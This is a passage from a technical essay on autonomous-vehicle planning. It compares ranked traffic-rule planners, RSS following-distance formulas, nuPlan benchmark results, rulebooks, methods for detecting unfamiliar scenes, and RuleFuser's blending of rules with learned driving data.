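Veer and colleagues used a different list of six rules on the highway. In order, the rules require the car to avoid collisions, not to cross a solid line, not to cross a dashed line, to finish aligned with the lane, to drive at 2 m/s or more, and to drive at 15 m/s or less. Under this list, stopping breaks only the fifth rule, while passing breaks the second. The table gives the resulting ranks, assuming the oncoming lane is empty and the passing car ends up aligned with the road. Ranks can be compared only within a column.

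| Plan | Seven rules, oncoming lane drivable | Seven rules, oncoming lane not drivable | Six highway rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at speed | 65 | 65 | 33 |
| Stop behind the wreck | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Pass slowly | 4 | 36 | 17 |

The car passes under the seven-rule list and stops under the six-rule list, though a detail of the map can reverse the decision to pass. Passing ranks higher under the seven-rule list because that list has no rule about lane markings, so passing would also rank higher on a blind bend if the planner detected no oncoming car. Under the six-rule list, the car waits indefinitely. The planner looks only a short way ahead each time, so stopping has the same rank after an hour as in the first second. Changing that would require a rule about waiting.

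Ranking plans by which rules they break also doesn't account for how badly they break them. If every candidate plan hits something, they all break the top rule, which forbids collisions, so the lower rules determine the ranking. A plan that stays in its lane and hits a wreck at 50 km/h then ranks above one that crosses the lane line and clips the wreck at 5 km/h.

### A following distance with a proof

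Some rules contain terms that have no obvious formula. *Mind the Gaps*, a 2025 paper on putting the British Highway Code into logic, cites Rule 171, which tells drivers to wait for a safe gap before moving off. The paper notes that people know how to handle terms like "safe gap", but a machine may need extra rules to supply the common sense.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to give such terms exact meanings. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the legal duty to take reasonable care. No car can guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS is meant only to keep the car from causing an accident. It formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing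 another.

For the first rule, imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as possible. The car behind takes a moment to respond, perhaps still accelerating, and then brakes until it stops. The minimum safe distance between them is

d = v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
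- τ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_f is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 441/8 = 55.125 metres to stop. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres, so the safe distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance is 441/12 = 36.75 metres, and the safe distance falls to 22 metres.

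The cars and speeds are the same in both cases, and only an assumption has changed. Other assumptions matter as much:

| Rear braking | Front braking | Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 22.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 27.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 36.3 m |
| 6 m/s² | No limit | 0.5 s | 47.0 m |

The last row covers the case where the car in front can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

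They prove that a car which starts braking in this way whenever the distance becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_f, and that the rear car can brake at b_r. A car that keeps a 22-metre gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road does not have this guarantee. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduces the result for motion along the lane in a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a proof. It also carries the result over to Python code for simulation. The theorem prover rules out mistakes in the logic, but it can't show that the chosen braking figures are correct.

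RSS has a second formula for cars approaching each other, which adds the distances each needs to stop. Suppose the car passing the wreck is moving at 5 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², while an oncoming car is moving at 14 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². With a response time of 1 second and the same acceleration of 2 m/s², they need about 68 metres between them. That is only enough for both cars to stop before they collide, so the passing car needs a longer clear view to complete the pass.

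### How PDM-Closed chooses a plan

RSS limits what a plan may do without choosing among plans. PDM-Closed forecasts the traffic, simulates and scores fifteen combinations of speed and lateral position, and follows the best one unless the emergency brake takes over. Dauner and colleagues gave it five target speeds because, with a single one, the car had been too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. Each proposal covers 4 seconds, and the forecast covers 8. A car never tracks a planned line exactly, so the planner simulates how the car would move if its controller tried to follow each proposal, and scores that movement.

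Le Large and colleagues add that the emergency brake slows the car at 4.05 m/s², which nuPlan still counts as comfortable, and activates only below 5 m/s. It therefore does nothing to prevent a collision at normal urban speeds.

The 2023 results on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, were lopsided. In reactive traffic, the other cars respond to the planner, while in non-reactive traffic they repeat their recorded movements.

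| Planner | Type | Reactive | Non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 |
| Replay of the human's drive | Recording | 80 | 94 |

A variant with a learned component for long-range forecasts won that year's nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The learned component improved the variant's open-loop score but did not change how the variant drove.

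Part of PDM-Closed's lead may come from its scoring function, which closely resembles nuPlan's own. The planner in effect rates its fifteen candidate plans with a near copy of the benchmark's metric. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) combined four standard pathfinding methods with four ways of choosing a trajectory, and gave all sixteen planners scoring functions of their own. The best scored 90.0 on non-reactive Val14, against 92.8 for PDM-Closed. Copying the metric is therefore not essential for a high score, although Look did tune the planners' weights against the official score on 84 training scenes.

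The simulated traffic may also have helped the rule-based planners. In reactive nuPlan scenes, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and stick to the centre of their lanes. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic traffic, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher.

### What has overtaken it

The 2023 ranking no longer holds. In the results Le Large and colleagues collected, Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 94.3 in non-reactive and 92.9 in reactive traffic on Val14 once rules refine its output. Their own system, which chooses between PDM-Closed and a learned planner, scores 95.6 and 94.2. Gigaflow also beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, with 93.8. The planner that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in *CaRL* (2025) comes close to PDM-Closed, with 91.3 and 90.6.

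Newer rule-based planners have also done better on harder scenes. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, Look's best planner scored 79.3, against 75 to 76 for PDM-Closed. But the set's designers chose scenes where PDM-Closed did poorly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks of rare scenes partly measure the limits of PDM-Closed's fixed set of proposals rather than the limits of rules in general. Its rule-based planner, which can change its route as it drives, scores well above PDM-Closed.

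Another limitation that Dauner and colleagues list is that PDM-Closed relies on a detailed map and exact positions for everything around it. Look tested whether rule-based planners still work without these. UniAD is a network that turns camera images into a trajectory, with separate parts for perception and planning. Look kept its perception, errors included, and replaced its planner with each of the sixteen rule-based ones in a simulator built from recordings of real streets. Nine of them drove better than UniAD's learned planner, which scored 32.0 out of 100. The best scored 41.8.

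The improvement was largest with standing and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenes, and the best rule-based planner hit it in 13. The rules brought no improvement against cars that steered straight at the vehicle. These results support using rules for the wreck, but Look's planners don't plot a path around every stationary vehicle. They make an exception for one standing straight in the middle of the lane, because it may only be waiting in traffic. This rule would treat a wreck in that position as part of a queue, and a network trained on queues might do the same.

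### The constant-velocity forecast

A rule against collisions depends on where other road users will be. The constant-velocity forecast assumes that each one will keep its present speed and direction, so it places a car moving at 14 m/s 42 metres further on after 3 seconds. If the driver starts braking at 4 m/s² now, the car will travel only 24 metres in that time, and a plan that seemed to leave 15 metres of room behind it will hit it. The forecast is exact for a stationary wreck, but it wrongly predicts that a pedestrian about to step off the kerb will stay there.

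The forecast is crude but useful in ordinary traffic. When Dauner and colleagues removed it, PDM-Closed's reactive score fell from 92 to 86. Removing the choice of speeds lowered the score only to 88, and removing the choice of lateral positions lowered it only to 89.

PDM-Closed does less well when people behave unexpectedly. In the interPlan scenes with jaywalkers, Hallgarten and colleagues found that it did worse than the plain Intelligent Driver Model it is built on. In one scene, PDM-Closed avoided a collision by swerving around the pedestrians at high speed. They attribute the poor result to a short look-ahead, which they give as 2 seconds, but Dauner and colleagues give 4 seconds for the proposals and 2 for the emergency brake.

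### Missing exceptions and changing priorities

Engineers can add a rule for each awkward case they think of. Jaeger and colleagues describe an extreme case, PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for the CARLA driving simulator. PDM-Lite receives the type and settings of each upcoming hazard from the simulator and applies a special rule for that type. On their test, it scored 73, against 64 for their learned planner. But CARLA has only a few types of hazard, and a car on a real street would not get this information in advance.

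Even a rule that covers the situation can reward the wrong behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues trained a planner with an older, hand-written reward that gave it credit for being at the correct speed, which is zero at a red light. Each part of the reward was reasonable, but together they had an unintended effect. The planner sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because the light would soon turn red and it could then collect the reward for standing still.

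Priorities can also depend on the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing cars against ranked rules, sorts the rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort. It presents its orderings only as baselines, because some situations, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, call for a different order. A car with a single fixed ranking would need a reliable way to recognise those situations, which is hard in unfamiliar scenes.

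### Rulebooks, when nobody agrees on a full ranking

A hierarchy requires deciding which of any two rules matters more. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy dropped this requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In their rulebooks, one rule may outrank another, two may be equal, or the relation between them may be undecided.

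Each rule has a score for how badly a plan breaks it, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed-limit rule might be the number of seconds spent above the limit, and the score for a rule about harming people might be the energy a crash transfers to their bodies. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a more important rule that x breaks less badly.

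Suppose an obstacle blocks part of a lane. The car can stay behind it (a), squeeze past within the lane (b), cross the lane boundary to leave more room (c), or do the same on a longer path (d). The top rule is not to get stuck. The next two rules, which are not ranked against each other, are to stay in the lane and to keep a certain clearance. The lowest rule is to prefer shorter paths. Plans b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d. Neither b nor c beats the other, because b breaks the clearance rule, c breaks the lane rule, and both satisfy the top rule, which is the only one ranked above those two.

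Adding a priority determines the order of the plans, which is b, c, d, a if lane keeping comes first and c, d, b, a if clearance does. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a missing priority, merging equal rules into a weighted sum, or adding a new rule below all the others never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix a few priorities and let manufacturers add the rest. The manufacturer still has to complete the ranking before the car drives, because the planner must pick one trajectory.

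nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited area of operation. The company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, including one against scaring farm animals. Censi and colleagues regard only the safety of people, at the top, as settled, and consider the order of the other groups open to discussion.

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that two familiar methods, the weighted sum and the full hierarchy, are special cases of a rulebook. A weighted sum gives all rules the same rank, while a full hierarchy gives each rule its own. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the approach to plans with uncertain outcomes, so a planner would not have to rely on a single forecast of what others will do.

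Because rulebooks measure the degree of each violation, a fully ranked one prefers the 5 km/h crash to the 50 km/h crash regardless of the lane markings. But fixed weights can no longer reproduce the ranking exactly. Even if the higher-ranked rule has a thousand times the weight of the lower-ranked one, a difference of 0.0001 in violations of the higher rule is outweighed by a difference of 1 in violations of the lower. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) gradually shrinks the weights of lower-ranked rules until they can no longer outweigh the higher-ranked ones.

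Censi and colleagues also show that a single priority can change what a planner does when a crash is unavoidable. Their planner was driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. At the permitted braking of 3.5 m/s², it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down and so would hit the other vehicle less hard. When collisions that were its own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and accepted a harder impact with the vehicle driving the wrong way. They argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that national regulations should set them after public debate.

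## Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

A planner can use a ranked list of rules to order its candidate plans. How well the training data covers the current scene determines whether that order should outweigh the learned planner's own choice. The system therefore has to measure how unfamiliar the scene is while it drives, without knowing in advance what will be unfamiliar about it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

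More recordings reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the world itself. Suppose half of all drivers at a junction turn left without signalling and half go straight. After 10,000 recordings, a planner can estimate those odds but still can't predict what the next driver will do. At the wreck beside the solid line, it can't predict what a human would do because it has hardly any recordings of such a scene.

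Only the wreck is a reason to give the rules more influence. At the junction, a constant-velocity forecast predicts that every driver will go straight, so switching to rules that rely on it would replace correct probabilities with a forecast that is wrong half the time. Caution may still be necessary at the junction, but the recordings show how cautiously people drive there.

One network's output can't separate the two kinds, since a 50/50 prediction could reflect either. Several networks trained on the same data can. The calculation uses entropy, H, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even choice between two outcomes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard decomposition, which in words is

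H(average prediction) = average H of the separate predictions + disagreement

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. If every network gives each outcome 50%, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half the networks instead give 99% to a left turn and the other half give 99% to going straight, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 is epistemic.

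Many detectors use total uncertainty and so confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues compared ordinary photographs containing several objects, about which an image classifier is rightly unsure, with images of classes it had never seen. Uncertainty scores were higher for the image from the unseen class in only about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

An unfamiliar situation may be inside or outside the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the designers approved. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but has few examples in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that appears often in the data, and no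 measure of data coverage will detect that failure.

### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. The networks tend to give different answers in situations missing from the recordings, because training pushes them towards the same answer only where recordings are plentiful.

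Running five networks takes about five times the computation of one, and *Mimir* (2025) lists the resources needed for deployment as a drawback of ensembles in driving. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces the computation by letting several small output networks share the large part that processes the scene. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times with different random parts switched off. It needs less memory and training than an ensemble but still requires repeated runs.

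Disagreement can predict failure well. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout to sort 113,000 simulated drives into ten groups by uncertainty. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% of drives ended in a collision, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain group. When uncertainty was converted into failure probabilities by a simple method, the predicted failure rates were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points on maps kept out of training. But 85% of drives in the most uncertain group succeeded, so a fallback that took over in all of them would mostly interrupt good driving.

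An ensemble can also agree when it shouldn't. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) points out that an ensemble trained to predict the next observation may not disagree about a hidden vehicle if the visible part of the scene is easy to predict. The child behind the parked bus is one such case.

Adding ordinary data may make unfamiliar situations harder to detect. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained the last layer of an image classifier on more and more pictures of three familiar classes. As they added pictures, the range of plausible models shrank and the epistemic signal became less useful for spotting other classes. Networks trained on millions of queues might likewise all classify the wreck as a queue. The experiment varied only one layer, and full networks can differ more, but the concern remains because car makers mostly add ordinary data.

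### Robust Imitative Planning

The best-known early attempt to plan with an ensemble, rather than only raise an alarm, is Robust Imitative Planning, or RIP. It comes from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. Each network k in the ensemble estimates q_k(y|x), the likelihood that an expert in scene x would follow trajectory y. The unfamiliarity of a plan is the variance of its log-likelihood across the networks:

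u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y|x) ]

To choose a plan, the pessimistic version of RIP gives each trajectory the lowest score that any network assigns it, then picks the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

y* = argmax_y [ min_k log q_k(y|x) + log p(G|y) ]

The last term favours trajectories that end near the goal G. A milder version averages the networks' scores instead. With invented log-likelihoods for the wreck, and leaving out the goal term, the two versions disagree:

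| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at speed | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −3.7 | 14.2 |
| Stop behind the wreck | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4.3 | 0.2 |
| Pass slowly | −2 | −6 | −7 | −7 | −5.0 | 4.7 |

Averaging the scores selects the plan that crashes, because two of the three networks score it highly, while the pessimistic version stops. But RIP contains no rule against collisions, so if the third network had also given −1 to continuing, both versions would have driven into the wreck, and the variance between the scores would have been zero.

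Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL to test this. The planners learned from a rule-based autopilot driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, then drove on road layouts absent from that town. The table shows how many runs reached their destination without an infraction. Deep Imitative Model is the single-model planner most similar to RIP, which uses an ensemble.

| Test | Single model | RIP, average | RIP, pessimistic |
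|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

These are large gains for a planner with no new data, though each row covers only 40 to 110 runs per method. Pessimism did not always work better. More than half of the roundabout runs still failed. In the busy town, another planner that read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator did slightly better than either version, at 65.5%.

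The researchers also collected 50 crashes per method and looked at the scores four seconds before each one. RIP's variance was a useful warning sign, while the single model's likelihood was not.

RIP was slow because it improved each trajectory through repeated small adjustments. Choosing from 64 fixed trajectories instead was 20 times faster and was no worse in familiar scenes, but it failed in unfamiliar ones. The 64 trajectories came from the training drives, so they may not have included the manoeuvres needed on the new roads. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that detecting an unfamiliar scene is not always enough to recover from it, and suggest that the car could then ask a human driver for help or default to a safe policy.

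RIP now serves mainly as a point of comparison, as it already did in *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022), which reused CARNOVEL. Newer planners often generate trajectories by diffusion, which refines random noise into a plan. One network can therefore produce many different candidates. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures uncertainty by the spread of these candidates. A simple rule that responds to the spread raised the planner's driving score by a modest 1.7%. The spread can mix the two kinds of uncertainty, since the candidates may also split at an ordinary junction.

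### Density from a normalizing flow

A second approach estimates how densely the training data covers the region around the present scene. A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation f, which turns the training data into a standard bell curve. The log-density of a scene x is then

log p(x) = log p_z( f(x) ) + log |∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how close the transformed scene lies to the centre of the bell curve, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For a single quantity, such as a following gap that averages 30 metres in the recordings with a standard deviation of 10, f(x) = (x − 30)/10. A gap of 60 metres is three standard deviations above the average, where the density is 90 times lower than at 30 metres.

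This method can fail badly on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the flow rated the average house number as vastly more likely than new photographs of the kind it had trained on. Two other types of density model also rated the house numbers as more likely.

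This is possible because the most likely outcome may not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet in practice that sequence never occurs. A detector that used likelihood would rate it as the most normal sequence. For a similar reason, a flow might assign a very high likelihood to a street where every car stands still, although Nalisnick and colleagues did not test driving scenes.

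A better density model does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues found cases in which a model that fitted the ordinary data more closely was worse at spotting unfamiliar data. Detection depends on how much more likely an input is under some other source than under the training data, and the training data alone can't provide that comparison.

Flows can still work on more compact inputs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used one to monitor robot arms trained by imitation. Its inputs were features extracted from the camera images, along with the robot's own state. Their score drops the stretching term and keeps only the distance from the centre of the bell curve. That choice fits the finding of Nalisnick and colleagues that the stretching term produced most of the house numbers' higher likelihood. Dropping the term may not fully solve the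 problem, because flows in which it was constant still gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. In the robot tests, this score was the most consistent of the nine compared, and it took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card. A competing method that sampled 256 possible actions at every step took 1.45 seconds, too slow for a moving robot. Patrikar and colleagues also use a flow, to set how much their result relies on the rules.

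### Distance in a feature space

Partway through its calculation, a planner's network has turned the scene into a list of numbers, its features. A third measure compares this list with the lists from training. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

where e is the present list, μ is the average of a group of training examples, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. A difference counts for more in a feature that rarely changes. The detector takes the distance to the nearest group. This costs very little, since the network computes the features anyway.

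This distance can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network keeps only the features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance was larger for a dog than for a familiar image in 53.7% of pairs, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. Similarly, a planner whose training never required it to tell a wreck from a queueing car could place both at nearly the same point.

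Networks also keep many features that don't help detect novelty. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to select the most informative features, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse for others, and no one can know in advance which kind a vehicle will encounter. Training a network on a collection of odd examples has the same problem. In one test, it improved detection but also cut the network's accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects seen under changed conditions.

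### Thresholds with a guarantee

All these measures output a number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a situation counts as unfamiliar. Conformal methods set the threshold from examples. Suppose a robot completes 99 successful runs. Engineers note the highest score in each run, sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest, and use the 95th as the threshold. The highest score in a new successful run is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. Comparing a score with the threshold takes almost no time while the robot is running.

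*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) states that the guarantee limits false alarms in new successful runs and holds only if those runs are exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information. It does not limit missed failures. It also applies to each camera view separately, so two cameras set at 5% could raise false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs.

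A similar multiplication affects the traffic-sign monitor in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025). The monitor tests how far an image's red, green and blue values lie from those of the training images, rather than using conformal thresholds. Its formula marks the sign reading as unreliable if the result for any one colour is at or below the 1% level, so the three tests together could flag up to 3% of ordinary images.

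Exchangeability also tends to fail when conditions change, which is when the detector matters most. Xu and colleagues tested real robot arms folding a towel and wiping up a spill, then introduced changes such as a crumpled towel or one in a new colour. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, some detectors flagged nearly every run under the changed conditions, including successful ones, which were often slow or jerky and so had high scores. Recalibrating for each new setting helped, but engineers must have already identified the setting and collected successful runs in it.

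The best score in each case averaged about 76% balanced accuracy across all tasks in simulation and 74% on the real arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. Picking the best score after seeing the results inflates these figures somewhat. Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because of how much computing they require.

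### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A detector catches 95% of those moments and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. A million moments then contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 95. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Catching every unfamiliar moment would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the original detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary moment in 10,500. At ten moments a second, a 1% rate would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds.

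The invented detector performs better than real ones tend to. Li and colleagues tested common uncertainty scores on image classifiers with a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images. On average, the scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

Requiring a warning to persist removes many false alarms. *LSRE* (2025), a monitor for hazards rather than for unfamiliarity, wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames in half an hour of normal simulated driving. A filter that ignores brief spikes cut this to 0.98%, about the rate in the example. The filter also delays real warnings, and a car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in half a second.

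A monitor with a low false-alarm rate in one setting may have a higher one in another. A monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) raised 0.34 false alarms a minute in calm city scenes and 7.5 a minute on motorway recordings outside its domain. The two sets used different sampling rates, so the comparison is rough. How much false alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them.

### Judging the plan instead of the scene

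A system can also check what would happen if it followed the proposed plan, without measuring how unfamiliar the situation is. Le Large and colleagues verify each plan in this way. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned forecast with fixed limits. A network predicts the progress and collision risk of each candidate action. A separate hand-written check, based on the robot's shape, reach and stopping distance, removes every action that breaks a limit. The network's predictions can only change the order of the remaining actions.

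In 600 simulated episodes, the combination succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the hand-written check alone. The share of collisions that the system failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. Zhong and colleagues' guarantee excludes anything that the check's model leaves out, such as an unexpected load, a blind spot in the sensors or an obstacle that bends.

The two approaches miss different failures:

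| Situation | Measuring unfamiliarity | Checking consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A parked bus with strange paintwork | Likely false alarm | Accepts a safe plan to pass it |
| A bad plan in ordinary traffic | No alarm | Rejects it if the traffic forecast is right |
| Ice, with a check that assumes dry-road braking | May raise an alarm | Accepts a following distance that is too short |
| A child hidden behind a bus | Probably no alarm | Accepts the plan unless a rule covers hidden people |

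Another option is to learn the warning signs of failure directly. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a small monitor to predict imminent failures from a driving network's internal features, without changing the network. This avoids treating every odd scene as dangerous, but the monitor needs examples of failures, and new kinds of failure may not resemble them.

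At the wreck, a consequence check will let the car wait for as long as the learned planner proposes, because a stationary car won't hit anything. An unfamiliarity measure could show that the training data gives no support for waiting there, but only if its features distinguish a wreck from a queue of traffic.

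## Blending rules and data by the amount of evidence

A system that uses an alarm for unfamiliar scenes treats scenes just above and just below the alarm's threshold completely differently. RuleFuser (Patrikar et al.) avoids this by reducing the weight of the rules as the amount of relevant training data increases.

### Turning rule scores into probabilities

The rules and the network have to be applied to the same plans, so RuleFuser first generates K candidate trajectories, smooth curves from the car's current state to various states it could reach within three seconds. Planning then means estimating, for each candidate k, the probability q_k that an expert driver would take it in this scene.

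The rule-based planner gives each candidate a reward R_k from its ranked list of seven rules. The Boltzmann formula, which comes from physics, turns the rewards into probabilities:

p_k = exp(R_k/ζ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/ζ)

The sum runs over all the candidates, and the temperature ζ sets how strongly the probabilities favor plans with higher rewards. Suppose that at the wreck beside the solid line, the rules assign a reward of 0 to continuing at speed, 2 to stopping and 1 to passing slowly. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of stopping to 0.87, and raising it to 5 lowers that probability to 0.40, but the ranking of the plans stays the same.

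### Pseudo-counts

The system also has to represent how firmly it holds these probabilities. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of q. It has one positive parameter β_k for each candidate, and its density is proportional to

q₁^(β₁−1) · q₂^(β₂−1) · … · q_K^(β_K−1)

The average value of q_k under this distribution is β_k divided by the sum of all the β's. The larger that sum, the more closely the distribution clusters around its average.

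Suppose the recordings contain this exact scene many times, and n_k of the drivers took candidate k. The probability of those counts is proportional to q₁^n₁ · … · q_K^n_K. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, which adds the exponents. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters β_k + n_k. The prior's parameters therefore act like counts of drivers seen earlier, so they are called pseudo-counts.

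Patrikar and colleagues set β_k = N_prior · p_k, where engineers choose the prior weight N_prior. With a weight of 100, the rules count as much as 100 imaginary drivers at the wreck, of whom about 9 continued, 67 stopped and 24 passed.

### Estimating the evidence

Real scenes never repeat exactly, so there are no true counts to add. A network estimates them instead:

n_k = N · p_ψ(z_k)

Here z_k is a short list of features describing the scene and candidate k together. A normalizing flow with parameters ψ gives p_ψ, the density of training data around those features, and N is the size of the training set. Because a density must integrate to 1, the network can raise it around common situations only by lowering it elsewhere.

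The amount of evidence depends on both the plan and the scene, so there may be plenty for braking behind a stopped car but little for swerving around it. A single flow handles every candidate plan. In an earlier version, Patrikar and colleagues explain that this is because the system draws new candidates for each scene, so a candidate's number doesn't identify the same plan from one scene to the next.

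Training requires only ordinary recordings. The network learns to give the largest share of the evidence to the candidate closest to what the human did. It also learns to correct each candidate's path, since the curves only roughly match how people drive. Training does not use the rules, so engineers can change the prior weight without retraining.

On the road, the system adds the two sets of counts and divides by their total:

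q̄_k = (N_prior · p_k + n_k) / (N_prior + E)

where E is the total evidence, the sum of all the n_k. The car follows the candidate with the highest q̄_k, with the network's correction added. The rules scored that candidate before the correction, and the correction does not shrink when evidence is low. In an unfamiliar scene, the car may therefore follow a path that the rules chose but the network then adjusted, with no further check.

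### The wreck with more and less data

Suppose the network splits its evidence at the wreck 5% to continuing, 5% to stopping and 90% to passing, and the prior weight is 100. The outcome then depends on the total:

| Total evidence | Continue | Stop | Pass | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | Stop |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Stop |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.57 | Pass |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 | Pass |

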